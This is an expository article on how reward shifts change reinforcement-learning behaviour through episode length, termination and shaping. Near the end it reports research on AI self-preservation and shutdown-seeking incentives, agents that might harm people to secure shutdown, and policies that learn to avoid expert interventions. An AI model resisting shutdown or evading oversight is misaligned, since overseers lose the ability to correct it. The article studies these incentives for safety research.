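# How adding a constant to reward changes agent behavior through episode length and termination

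## Reward, return and why learned rewards have no fixed zero

Reinforcement learning trains an agent, usually a program, by giving it numbers called rewards after its actions. The agent learns to increase the total of these rewards. Someone has to choose the rewards or fit them to human judgments, and this determines both how much better one action is than another and where zero lies. The position of zero is easy to overlook because adding the same constant c to every reward (a *reward shift*) doesn't change the differences between rewards.

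An agent in a small grid moves one cell per step until it reaches the only exit, which ends the run. If each step earns −1, the direct route from a cell three steps away totals −3 and a ten-step detour totals −10, so the best plan is to go straight to the exit. Adding 2 to every reward still treats all steps alike, but each step now earns +1, so the direct route totals 3, the detour totals 10, and wandering forever beats both. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) uses a grid of this kind to show that with any positive reward per step, every optimal policy avoids the goal that the designer wanted the agent to reach.

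### States, policies and return

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. A *state* describes the agent's situation at one time step, here the cell it occupies, and an *action* is something it can do in that state. After each action, the environment produces a next state and a reward, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state.

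What the agent tries to maximize is the *return*, the sum of rewards over an episode. Many algorithms count later rewards for less, by means of a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026), in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems*, give the standard definition, which for an episode with T rewards comes to

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹R_T.

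With γ = 1, the return is a plain sum of rewards. With γ = 0.9, three rewards of 1 are worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, and an endless stream of them is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Discounting keeps the return finite, but at +1 per step the grid agent still gets a higher return by staying forever (10) than by leaving after three steps (2.71). At −1 per step, leaving is better (−2.71 versus −10). The *value* of a state is the expected return from that state onward under a given policy, and an optimal policy is one with the highest expected return.

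An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, such as one play of a game, and its *length* is the number of rewarded steps it contains. Continuing tasks never end. Whether a task is episodic or continuing can depend on the rewards. *On the Convergence of the Monte Carlo Exploring Starts Algorithm* (2020) defines a task as episodic if every optimal policy reaches the terminal state with probability one. By that definition, the grid is episodic at −1 per step but not at +1, although its cells, moves and exit are the same.

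### What the agent is credited with after the end

*Termination* is an end of the episode after which the agent earns no more reward. The theory of Markov decision processes doesn't naturally include stopping, so theorists represent it with an *absorbing state*, an imagined state that the agent enters at termination and never leaves, and in which every step earns zero. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski et al., 2024), which describes a widely used library of training environments, treats termination this way and so sets the value after a terminal state to 0.

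Ending an episode implicitly assigns zero reward to everything afterwards, even if the designer never specifies it. The agent in the grid therefore chooses between staying and leaving by comparing the reward for ordinary steps with zero. It does better to leave when each step gives −1 and to stay when each gives +1. When a designer adds c to "every reward", the constant normally applies only to the steps the agent actually takes. The imagined steps in the absorbing state still give zero, so the shift raises or lowers the value of continuing relative to ending.

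Episodes can also stop for reasons unrelated to the task, since researchers have limited time and computers have limited memory. *Truncation* means cutting an episode off this way, at a time limit or, for a language model, at a limit on the number of tokens (the word fragments in which the model writes). Towers and colleagues illustrate the difference between termination and truncation with a racing car that has to complete a number of laps. If the finish line is a termination, the car may cross it at a speed that would make it crash a moment later, because the episode ends before the crash. If the finish line is a truncation, the agent should drive as though the race continued, so it gives up some reward within the laps but drives more safely near the end.

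Many algorithms judge an action by the reward it brought plus an estimate of the value of the next state. They replace this estimate with zero when an episode terminates but keep it when the episode is truncated, because the agent could have continued to earn reward. *rl-triton* (2026), a library of fast routines for these calculations, implements both rules. OpenAI Gym, the predecessor of Gymnasium, did not clearly separate the two cases. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a gridworld experiment in which an agent that treated its time limit as a termination failed to learn the policy that would be best without a limit.

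The size of the error from a false termination depends on the reward's zero point. If ordinary steps earn about 0 on average, a false termination erases little value. If a designer adds 10 to each reward and γ is 0.99, the same false termination erases about 10/(1 − 0.99) = 1,000.

### Scores learned from comparisons

A designer who writes rewards by hand chooses where zero is, but when rewards are learned from human judgments, the data may not determine it. Developers often train a *reward model*, a learned function that scores behavior or text, on comparisons in which a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. People find this easier than giving each answer a number, but a comparison gives no information about the level of either score.

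The standard statistical tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which goes back to a paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry from 1952. It gives each item a hidden score and sets the probability that a person prefers A to B to

P(A preferred to B) = e^(score of A) / (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)).

The right-hand form contains only the difference between the scores. If A has a score of 2 and B a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted probability is 0.73. Adding 10 to both scores multiplies the numerator and denominator of the first form by e¹⁰, which cancels, so the prediction is still 0.73. Adding 10 to A alone would raise it above 0.9999, and doubling both original scores would raise it to 0.88. Comparisons can therefore determine the difference between two scores, provided that people's choices are noisy in the way the model assumes, but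 no amount of comparison data can determine the scores' absolute values.

Statisticians remove the ambiguity by convention. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) requires the scores of all items to sum to zero, which makes the solution unique without adding any information about the items. Reward models for language are often normalized in a similar way. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) mention earlier work that normalizes the scores so that their average is zero for each prompt. A score of zero then means that an answer is average among those compared, not that it is neutral or as good as stopping. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, describes a reward model as "not an absolute measurement device".

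People compare answers to the same prompt, so a different constant can be added to the scores for each prompt. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) makes this point. The invented scores below are for two prompts with two answers each.

| | Original scores | Predicted preference for the first answer | Constant added | New scores | New prediction |
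|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 2 and 1 | 0.73 | 10 | 12 and 11 | 0.73 |
| Prompt 2 | 0.5 and −1 | 0.82 | 20 | 20.5 and 19 | 0.82 |

No prediction changes, and no comparison in the training data could favor one set of scores over the other. But both answers to prompt 1 score higher than both answers to prompt 2 in the original set and lower in the new one.

Whether this matters depends on what happens to the scores next. Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not matter in the usual way of training a language model on them, where the model should score highly without drifting far from a reference model. The best policy for that problem gives each answer y to a prompt x a probability proportional to

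(probability of y under the reference model) × e^(r(x, y)/β),

where r is the score and β sets the price of drifting. Adding a constant f(x) to all scores for the prompt multiplies every answer's weight by the same factor, e^(f(x)/β). The probabilities have to sum to one, so the factor drops out. The protection ends once someone compares scores between prompts, for instance to keep only the best-scoring part of a dataset, a use that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, examine. It also ends when someone puts the scores through a curved function before training, because the curve bends different stretches of the scale differently.

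The constant is also undetermined in control tasks, where people compare short clips of an agent's behavior and a clip's score is the sum of its rewards. Knox and colleagues note that adding a constant to the reward changes the totals of two equal-length clips by the same amount, so it cancels in the comparison. Comparing such clips therefore can't distinguish the grid with −1 per step from the grid with +1 per step.

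### Utility over outcomes and reward per step

Adding a constant to reward can change an agent's behavior, which may surprise readers who know decision theory. In the theory of expected utility, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out in the 1940s, a utility function assigns a number to each complete outcome, and a rational agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. Replacing the utility U with aU + b, where a is positive, leaves every choice the same. This is a *positive affine* change, like the one from Celsius to Fahrenheit. Because the probabilities of the outcomes sum to one, the expected value of aU + b is a times the expected value of U, plus b, and b is the same for every option. For example, if one option yields a sure 6 and another an even chance of 10 or 0, their expected utilities are 6 and 5. With a = 2 and b = 30, these become 42 and 40, so the agent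 still picks the first option.

The theorem also applies to agents in reinforcement learning, provided the constant is added to the return of the whole episode. Each episode is an outcome, and its return serves as its utility. Adding 20 to the return of each route in the grid changes −3 and −10 to 17 and 10, so the short route is still better. Adding 2 to the reward at each *step* reverses the order, because the three-step route gains 6 and the ten-step route gains 20. Shifting the zero point of the rewards therefore gives longer episodes a bonus, or a penalty if the constant is negative, because the constant is added more times. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number avoids this effect, since it multiplies all returns by the same number.

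Adding a constant to the reward at each step is therefore harmless when the agent cannot influence episode length. Knox and colleagues observe that if all episodes from a given state last equally long, every return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same. The same can hold for a language model that receives one score for a complete answer. If the answer is treated as a single action, each episode has one rewarded step, however many words the answer contains.

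### Objective effects and learning effects

A reward shift can change the outcome of training in two ways, which call for different remedies. An *objective effect* is a change in which policy has the highest expected return. The reversal in the grid is an example, and a perfect optimizer would show it as reliably as a poor one, perhaps more so. A *learning effect* is a change in what training finds while the best policy stays the same.

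Continuing tasks, which never end, isolate the effect of a reward shift on learning. When future rewards are discounted in these tasks, adding c to every reward raises the value of every state by c/(1 − γ) under every policy, so the ranking of policies doesn't change. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) nonetheless reports that standard methods perform much worse after such a shift.

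A large offset shared by all state values makes them harder to estimate. In one of their examples, a process cycles through three states and earns +3 on one transition and 0 on the other two. With γ = 0.8, the values of the states are 6.15, 3.93 and 4.92. With γ = 0.99, they are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The gap between the best and worst states is about 2 in both cases, but in the second, estimates that start at zero must rise to about 100, separately for each state, before they can represent that gap properly. Small errors along the way can obscure the differences on which good decisions depend. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists the common rule of taking the action with the highest estimated value among those unaffected by a constant common to all actions in a state. Such a constant would therefore do no harm if the estimates were exact,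 but they are not exact during training.

Longer training can remove a learning effect. Naik and colleagues had algorithms estimate the values of a fixed policy in a chain of seven states, over 50,000 steps and 50 repetitions. The standard algorithm started with a far larger error than one that subtracted the true average reward from each reward, but it eventually reached the same accuracy. With an objective effect, longer training only brings the agent closer to the wrong policy.

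Subtracting the average reward from every reward speeds up learning in continuing tasks. But De Asis and colleagues warn that in tasks that terminate, this reward shift changes the return by an amount that depends on how long the episode still has to run, which may change the best policy.

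## When adding a constant changes the best policy

Adding c to every reward changes the return of an episode by c times its length. For an episode with T rewards and no discounting, the new return is

(R₁ + c) + (R₂ + c) + … + (R_T + c) = G + cT.

With a discount factor γ below 1, the constants shrink along with the rewards, and the new return is

G + c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹) = G + c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ).

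The fraction (1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ) is the *discounted length* of the episode. At γ = 0.9 it is 2.71 for three steps, 6.51 for ten steps and 10 for an episode that never ends, so late steps add little. One policy can produce episodes of many lengths, because chance plays a part in most tasks. Its expected return after the shift is therefore

J(π) + c·L(π),

where J(π) is the expected return of policy π before the shift and L(π) is its expected discounted length. When γ = 1, L(π) is simply the expected number of steps.

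### When the ranking survives

If L(π) is the same for every policy, adding a constant doesn't change how the policies rank. This is the case in continuing tasks, in episodes of fixed length, and in tasks with random endings that the agent can't influence. For example, if every step has a 10% chance of being the last, whatever the agent does, the expected discounted length is 1/(1 − 0.9γ) for every policy.

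Adding a constant can change the best policy even when policies have the same average number of steps, because discounting gives early steps more weight. Suppose one policy always takes five steps and another takes either one or ten, with equal probability. The second averages 5.5 steps, but at γ = 0.9 its expected discounted length is 3.76, compared with 4.10 for the first. Adding a positive constant therefore favors the first policy, even though its episodes are shorter on average.

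Like some other papers, *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning* (2023) states without qualification that a constant shift is harmless, but the proof of its lemma is correct only for tasks that never end. The proof uses *Q-values*. The Q-value of an action in a state is the expected return from taking that action and then behaving optimally. According to the proof, adding c to every reward raises all Q-values by the same constant k, so the best action stays the same. On an ordinary step, the immediate reward rises by c and the value of the next state rises by k, so k = c + γk, where γ is the discount factor. This gives k = c/(1 − γ). But a step that ends the episode has no next state, so its Q-value rises only by c.

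*Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (2022) makes the same general claim. Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that the claim lacks a condition on terminal states, and that without this condition the shift can change the optimal policy.

Adding a constant doesn't always change the best policy, even when policies differ in episode length. Suppose the best policy's expected return is g higher than that of a longer policy, whose expected discounted length is greater by d. A positive constant must exceed g/d before the longer policy becomes better, so a small constant may change nothing. But if policies of different lengths are tied for best, even a tiny constant breaks the tie. For example, in an undiscounted task whose only reward is 1 for reaching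 a goal, every policy that is sure to reach the goal has a return of 1, however long it takes. Among these policies, any negative constant favors the fastest, and any positive constant favors slower ones.

### How the best policy changes as the constant grows

As c increases, the expected discounted length of the optimal policy can stay the same or rise, but it can never fall. To prove this, take two constants c₁ < c₂. Let π₁ be an optimal policy under c₁ and π₂ an optimal policy under c₂, and write J₁, L₁, J₂ and L₂ for their expected returns before the shift and their expected discounted lengths, all finite. Each policy is at least as good as the other under its own constant:

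J₁ + c₁L₁ ≥ J₂ + c₁L₂

J₂ + c₂L₂ ≥ J₁ + c₂L₁

Adding the two inequalities cancels J₁ and J₂. What remains is

(c₂ − c₁)(L₂ − L₁) ≥ 0.

Since c₂ − c₁ is positive, L₂ can't be smaller than L₁. The proof requires no assumptions about the states, the actions or the original rewards, and it holds for any choice among policies tied for best.

The first inequality rearranges to J₁ − J₂ ≥ c₁(L₂ − L₁), and if c₁ is zero or positive, the right-hand side can't be negative. Raising a constant that is already zero or positive therefore never improves the optimal policy as measured by the original rewards. By the same argument, the second inequality shows that lowering a negative constant further never improves it either. De Asis and colleagues note that subtracting a large enough constant makes it optimal to end the episode as fast as possible, and adding a large enough one makes it optimal to avoid ending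 it.

In a small example, an undiscounted task lasts at most 100 steps, and the agent has three options. It can exit at once (return 1, length 1), finish the task (return 3, length 5) or stall until the limit (return 0, length 100). Adding c to the reward at every step changes the returns to 1 + c, 3 + 5c and 100c, so the best option depends on c.

| c | Exit | Finish | Stall | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
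| −1 | 0 | −2 | −100 | Exit |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −50 | Exit and finish tie |
| 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | Finish |
| 0.03 | 1.03 | 3.15 | 3 | Finish |
| 0.04 | 1.04 | 3.2 | 4 | Stall |
| 1 | 2 | 8 | 100 | Stall |

Exiting and finishing earn the same total reward when 1 + c = 3 + 5c, or c = −0.5. Finishing and stalling earn the same total reward when 3 + 5c = 100c, or c = 3/95 (about 0.032). The agent therefore exits when c is below −0.5, finishes the task when c is between −0.5 and 0.032, and stalls when c is above 0.032.

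The safe range extends much further for penalties than for bonuses. The agent gives up on the task only when the penalty reaches half a point per step, but a bonus of about 0.03 points per step, roughly a hundredth of the return for finishing, makes it stall, because stalling collects the bonus 95 more times than finishing does. With a limit of 1,000 steps, this upper threshold would drop to 3/995, or about 0.003. Discounting raises it instead. If the three options had the same returns after discounting at γ = 0.9, their discounted lengths would be 1, 4.10 and almost 10, and the agent would start to stall only at a bonus of about 0.51.

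### A larger shift on the last step

In a discounted task, a designer can cancel the effect on length by treating the last step differently. De Asis and colleagues derive the correction for algorithms that subtract an estimate b of the average reward, so in their case c = −b. The rule is to add c to the reward on every ordinary step and c/(1 − γ) to the reward on the *terminal transition*, the step that ends the episode. For an episode of T steps, the additions sum to

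c(1 + γ + … + γᵀ⁻²) + γᵀ⁻¹ · c/(1 − γ)

= c(1 − γᵀ⁻¹)/(1 − γ) + cγᵀ⁻¹/(1 − γ)

= c/(1 − γ).

Every episode gains c/(1 − γ), regardless of its length T. An episode that never ends gains the same amount from its ordinary steps alone.

The rule works because it extends the constant to the imagined steps in the absorbing state, where an ordinary shift leaves the reward at zero. If each of those steps also earned c, ending the episode would no longer let the agent avoid a negative constant or make it lose a positive one. The correction adds the constant for the last real step and the discounted constants for all the imagined steps at once, as a single reward of c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ) on the last real step.

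In the small grid where each step gives a reward of −1 and the exit is three steps away, adding 2 to every reward made wandering forever better than leaving. With γ = 0.9, the correct amount to add on the last step is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20, so ordinary steps earn +1 and the step through the exit earns +19.

| Route | Return before the shift | After adding 2 to every step | With the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
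| Three steps to the exit | −2.71 | 2.71 | 17.29 |
| Ten steps to the exit | −6.51 | 6.51 | 13.49 |
| Wandering forever | −10 | 10 | 10 |

The plain shift reverses the order of the routes, while the corrected one adds 20 to each return and leaves the order alone.

A program can apply the correction by adding c to the last reward as usual and setting the value after the end to c/(1 − γ) instead of zero. This gives the same total as changing the last reward separately, since c + γc/(1 − γ) = c/(1 − γ). De Asis and colleagues use this method to extend reward centering to tasks that end.

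### Potential-based shaping

The correction is a special case of an older result about *reward shaping*, the practice of adding rewards to guide an agent while it learns. Careless shaping can change the task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2024) cites the example of a simulated bicycle rider that earned extra reward for moving toward a goal and learned to ride in small circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without reaching the goal.

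Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids this. The designer chooses a *potential* Φ, a function that gives each state a number, and on each move from a state s to a state s′ adds

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

In potential-based shaping, the agent gains a state's potential when it enters the state and loses that potential when it leaves. "Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations" proves that any other addition to the reward may make a suboptimal policy look best, unless one makes further assumptions about the task, such as that all policies have the same discounted length.

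Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, works out what happens in an episode that ends. Each intermediate state's potential appears twice in the discounted sum, once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and cancels. Only the first and last potentials remain, so for an episode that starts in s₀ and ends after T steps in s_T,

shaped return = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

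The starting potential is the same for every policy, so it can't affect which one is best. But the agent's actions influence where and when the episode ends, so γᵀΦ(s_T) can change the best policy. Grześ removes this term by setting the potential to zero wherever an episode ends.

A constant shift corresponds to a potential that is the same in every state. If Φ(s) = −c/(1 − γ) everywhere, then F = −(γ − 1)c/(1 − γ) = c on every step. Müller and Kudenko give the same potential in the form c/(γ − 1). If the terminal state keeps this potential too, the extra terms in Grześ's formula come to

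−γᵀc/(1 − γ) + c/(1 − γ) = c(1 − γᵀ)/(1 − γ),

which is the discounted length times c, as before. If the terminal potential is zero, the last step instead earns F = 0 + c/(1 − γ), which is exactly the correction. An uncorrected constant shift is therefore potential-based shaping with the wrong value at the end.

In another example, Grześ shows that a bad terminal potential can lead an agent to a worse choice even when all episodes have the same length. The agent chooses between two terminal states, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000 and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. The shaped rewards are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent picks the state with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Grześ had earlier proposed leaving the shaping reward off the final step, but found that this didn't solve the problem, because the potentials of the states just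 before the end can differ in the same way. Leaving a constant c off the final step wouldn't neutralize it either, because the total added would be c(1 − γᵀ⁻¹)/(1 − γ), which still depends on T.

Setting the terminal potential to zero is sufficient but not always necessary. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* gives the general condition that the term left over at the end must not depend on the agent's actions. It also points out that every step around a cycle can have a positive shaping reward, which corrects the common description of shaping as giving an agent nothing for going around a cycle. A corrected shift with a positive c is an extreme case, since every step of every cycle earns c. The agent still loses nothing by leaving, because the larger amount on the last step makes up for the steps it skips.

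### What the correction leaves behind

A corrected shift doesn't change which policy is best, but it can still change how the agent learns. Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping rewards makes the same updates as an agent without them whose initial Q-values are higher by Φ(s). For a constant shift, Φ is −c/(1 − γ) in every state where the agent acts, so adding a positive constant is equivalent to lowering the initial Q-values, and adding a negative constant is equivalent to raising them. High initial Q-values tend to make an agent explore, because each action it tries turns out worse than expected and the untried ones look better, while low initial Q-values tend to make it repeat the first action that works.

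An agent's starting Q-values can greatly affect how quickly it learns. Müller and Kudenko trained agents to cross a 25-by-25 grid, using the true value of each state as the potential. Agents converged quickly when all Q-values started at zero, but hadn't converged after 100,000 training steps when they started at −1 or 1. The best policy was the same in all three cases.

The large adjustment on the last step can also mislead an agent early in training. At γ = 0.99, it is 100 times the constant added on ordinary steps. Müller and Kudenko warn that if the adjustment is positive, the agent may concentrate on ending episodes in any terminal state it has found, including bad ones. If it is negative, the agent may avoid all terminal states, including the goal. The correct policy still has the highest expected return, but the agent may take longer to find it.

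*Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) deliberately keeps nonzero terminal potentials in a task that gives reward only at a goal. If the terminal potential were zero, all attempts from the same start that miss the goal would have the same return, so an agent couldn't learn from the return how close it came. Keeping the potentials means the shaped task may have a different best policy, so the method trains two learners on the same experience. One learner uses the shaped rewards and chooses the actions, while the other uses the original rewards and supplies the final policy. The second learner converges to the best policy for the original task if its algorithm can learn from actions chosen by another policy. The bias then affects only which experience the learners collect.

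### Tasks without discounting

The correction c/(1 − γ) grows without limit as γ approaches 1 and is undefined at γ = 1. De Asis and colleagues avoid this by choosing the total addition to the return, B, instead of the addition per step, c. They add (1 − γ)B to the reward on each ordinary step and B to the reward on the terminal transition. When γ is below 1, this is the same rule as before, with B = c/(1 − γ). At γ = 1, only the terminal reward changes, so every episode that ends gains exactly B.

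This version requires episodes to end eventually. A policy that might run forever may never collect B, so comparing it with policies that end is no longer fair. If the agent in the three-option example could also wait forever for a return of 0, setting B = −4 would lower the return from exiting to −3 and from finishing to −1, and waiting forever would become the best choice. De Asis and colleagues also prove that their algorithm's value estimates converge without discounting. The proof joins successive episodes into one endless sequence and assumes that the policy keeps returning to every state in it, including the terminal ones.

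At γ = 1, a fixed amount on the last step cannot cancel a constant c on the ordinary steps, because the constants add up to more in longer episodes. The amount must depend on when the episode ends. If the task has a known limit of H steps, the designer can add c(H − T) at the end of an episode that lasts T steps, as though the agent had gone on earning c until the limit. In the three-option example with c = 1, exiting then earns 2 + 99 = 101, finishing earns 8 + 95 = 103 and stalling earns 100. Finishing is best again, and each return is 100 higher than before the shift.

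### Time limits

Even a correct formula fails if the training program marks the end of the task incorrectly. The 100-step limit in the three-option example was part of the task, but many limits exist only to restart training from varied situations. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* recommends treating the two kinds of limit differently.

If the time limit is part of the task, the agent needs to know how much time is left. In the paper's example, the agent can stay where it is for no reward or jump once for a reward of 1, after which it loses 1 on every remaining step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent can't learn to do this if it doesn't know how much time is left.

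If the time limit is only a convenience of training, reaching it is a truncation. The learner should then still *bootstrap*, which means using its estimate of the next state's value in place of the rewards it hasn't observed.

Treating the time limit as a real ending replaces the estimate with zero, which makes the effect of the constant depend on episode length again. Suppose a designer adds c to every reward and applies the correction at real endings, but the program also stops episodes after H steps and counts no reward after that. The shift then adds c/(1 − γ) to the return of an episode with a real ending, but only c(1 − γᴴ)/(1 − γ) to the return of one that reaches the limit. With c = 1, γ = 0.99 and H = 200, these amounts are 100 and about 86.6. A positive constant therefore gives the agent a reason to end the task before the limit, and a negative constant gives it a reason to continue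 until the limit.

The error can also occur in a task that never ends, where adding a constant should not change the best policy. According to *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, a time limit looks like random termination to an agent that cannot observe the time, and the apparent probability of termination depends on the agent's behavior. In the starting state, that probability appears to be 1/T per step if the agent stays there for a whole episode of T steps, and zero if it always leaves at once. Treating time limits as real endings therefore distorts the values of some states more than others, and a large constant increases the distortion.

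In one of the paper's experiments, an agent loses 1 on each step through a grid, and training stops each attempt after 200 steps. If the program treats this limit as a real ending, it ignores the penalties that would have followed, so a state in which the agent was still lost when time ran out looks better than it is. The agent learned from a store of past experience, and with this error its performance fell quickly as the store grew. With bootstrapping at the limit, the agent learned much faster, and the size of the store made almost no difference. In another experiment, a simulated one-legged robot trained with bootstrapping on episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, about two hours of simulated time.

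Treating an interruption as a termination can change behavior even when the designer attaches no reward to it. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (2026) studies policies that learn from an expert who can stop them. When each stop was treated as a termination, the policy learned to avoid being stopped even with the reward for interventions set to zero, because a stop cut off all the other rewards it could have earned. The part of the objective meant to keep the policy close to its earlier behavior failed to do so, and the policy's success rate collapsed. The paper instead treats stops as truncations and bootstraps from the next state.

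Adding c/(1 − γ) at the time limit as well would restore only the constant's share of the missing value. The program would still count the original future rewards as zero.

Grześ nonetheless advises setting the potential to zero at any state where a trajectory stops, including one cut off after a fixed number of steps. This is correct for a learner that sums the rewards up to the cutoff and counts nothing after it. A learner that bootstraps at the cutoff has to keep the potential there. Shaping lowers the value of the state s_T by Φ(s_T), so the bootstrapped estimate adds −γᵀΦ(s_T) to the return, which cancels the +γᵀΦ(s_T) left over from the shaping rewards. For a constant shift, a bootstrapping learner therefore needs the larger addition c/(1 − γ) only on steps that end the task, and the ordinary c on steps that merely reach the training limit.

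## Reward sign and an agent's interest in its own termination

If every step brings a negative reward and termination counts as zero, an agent does best to end the episode as soon as it can. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) prove a version of this for idealized, highly general agents. In their setting, termination ends the agent's whole existence, so where zero falls in the range of rewards determines whether the agent preserves or destroys itself.

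Martin and colleagues consider two main agents. *AIμ* knows its true environment, μ, including the probability of everything that can follow each action, and it picks the policy with the highest expected discounted reward. *AIXI*, a mathematical model of general intelligence, has to learn its environment. It starts by giving some weight to every environment in a vast class of computer programs, with more weight on simpler programs, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule as it observes what happens. No computer could carry out these calculations, and Martin and colleagues caution that agents people can build may behave differently.

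### Death as missing probability

On each step, the agent acts and receives a *percept*, which consists of an observation and a reward. In an ordinary probability model, the probabilities of the possible percepts sum to 1. AIXI also uses *semimeasures*, whose probabilities may sum to less than 1, because some programs never produce their next output and no general procedure can identify them all in advance. Martin and colleagues interpret the shortfall as the probability that the agent dies:

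probability of death on this step = 1 − (sum of the probabilities of all percepts).

If a model assigns probability 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other percept, the remaining 0.1 is the probability that the agent receives no percept and dies. It can't act again because its policy needs the latest percept as input.

The value of an action is a sum over percepts, each weighted by its probability. If the probabilities sum to less than 1, the missing probability adds nothing to the value, just like an outcome worth zero. Martin and colleagues prove that every policy keeps the same value if the missing probability is treated as the probability of entering an absorbing state in which every reward is 0. The agent therefore acts as though death were worth zero, even though nobody chose that number and the agent's model may contain no concept of death.

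### The effect of the reward range

The two theorems on reward range apply when AIμ can take an action that would certainly kill it immediately. By the argument above, that action has a value of zero. Martin and colleagues also assume that rewards are bounded and that at least one available action has a nonzero value. If no reward can be negative, that nonzero value is positive, so AIμ avoids the lethal action. If all rewards are negative, every action that leaves some chance of survival has a negative value, so AIμ takes a lethal one.

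Death is worth 0, so it is the worst possible outcome when rewards are between 0 and 1 and the best when they are between −1 and 0. An agent that could receive exactly 0 forever would be indifferent between that and dying, which is why the second theorem requires negative rewards. Subtracting 1 from every reward moves rewards from the first range to the second. For example, if staying alive gives a reward of 0.6 per step forever and γ = 0.9, the shift changes the value of survival from 6 to −4 but leaves the value of death at 0.

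Martin and colleagues call the reversal surprising, because adding a constant doesn't change the ranking of policies in a model whose probabilities sum to 1. Here the constant applies only to the steps when the agent is alive, as in J(π) + c·L(π). If the designer wrote a death state into the model and subtracted 1 there too, death would be worth −10 and AIμ would stay alive.

Positive rewards don't make the agent avoid every risk of death. Suppose a safe action has a value of 5, and a risky one has a value of 8 if the agent survives, which has an 80% chance, and 0 if it dies. The risky action's expected value is 6.4, so AIμ takes it. If rewards can be positive or negative, the agent compares the value of continuing with zero in each situation, so it may preserve itself in one and end itself in another.

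### What a learning agent believes about its own death

AIXI has to estimate how likely it is to die. This estimate correctly approaches zero in an environment without any risk of death, but it also approaches zero in a risky environment if AIXI survives.

To show why, Martin and colleagues compare AIXI's belief in the risky environment with its belief in a safe version, in which the percept probabilities are scaled up to sum to 1. If the true risk of death is 10% per step, the risky model gives each survived step a probability of 0.9 and the safe one gives it 1, so each survived step multiplies the odds in favor of the risky model by 0.9. Odds that start even fall to 0.35 after ten steps and to about 0.005 after fifty. Only the agent's death could count in favor of the risky model, and the agent can't learn from its own death, so AIXI becomes more confident that the environment is safe the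 longer it survives.

AIXI has this confidence only about the actions it takes. In one example, the agent can stay safely where it is or jump off a cliff and die. AIXI never jumps, and the risky and safe models make the same predictions as long as it stays put, so it still considers the jump possibly fatal.

The proofs don't depend on the sign of the rewards. If a learner with negative rewards tried to terminate itself by an unreliable method and survived, it would therefore become less confident that the method could work.

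### Negative rewards as a tripwire

Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest using negative rewards as a *tripwire*, a safeguard that stops an AI system before it becomes dangerous. Other tripwires require a designer to specify a condition that the system must not violate, and a sufficiently intelligent system might find a way around it. A system with only negative rewards would have an incentive to self-destruct once it became competent enough to do so, before it could improve itself further. Martin and colleagues acknowledge that such a system would itself be a risk, and that it would be very difficult to design a relatively safe way for it to self-destruct.

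The theorem assumes that a lethal action is already available. An agent without one would have a reason to change its surroundings until it had one. If survival is worth −4, the agent would accept any one-time loss smaller than 4 to terminate immediately, and harm to other people would deter it only if that harm lowered its rewards. In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) object that a shutdown-seeking system might behave badly so that people shut it down, or do serious harm to ensure that they could never turn it back on. The second worry is consistent with the theorem, because death in the theorem is permanent, whereas a restarted system would earn negative rewards again.

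The tripwire also detects a system's ability to end itself rather than its ability to cause harm. A system with access to its own files might delete itself long before it was useful, let alone dangerous. One without that access could become dangerous before it gained any way to end itself.

Even then, the incentive exists only while death has a higher expected return than survival. Giving the agent a reward of −1 for every step after death would remove it, as the example above shows. Subtracting the average reward from every reward, as reward centering does, would make above-average steps positive again and weaken or remove the incentive wherever the agent could expect enough of them.

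Later proposals make shutdown an explicit goal. Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, propose systems whose only final goal is to be shut down. They argue that this could work in reinforcement learning and reveal dangerous capabilities, and that it can overcome the objection that such systems would manipulate people into shutting them down. Conitzer (2026), in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, examines when it would be a good idea to give a system the primary goal of being turned off. Under such proposals, the system does useful work in order to be shut down. Uniformly negative rewards don't encourage this.

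### Preferences only between trajectories of equal length

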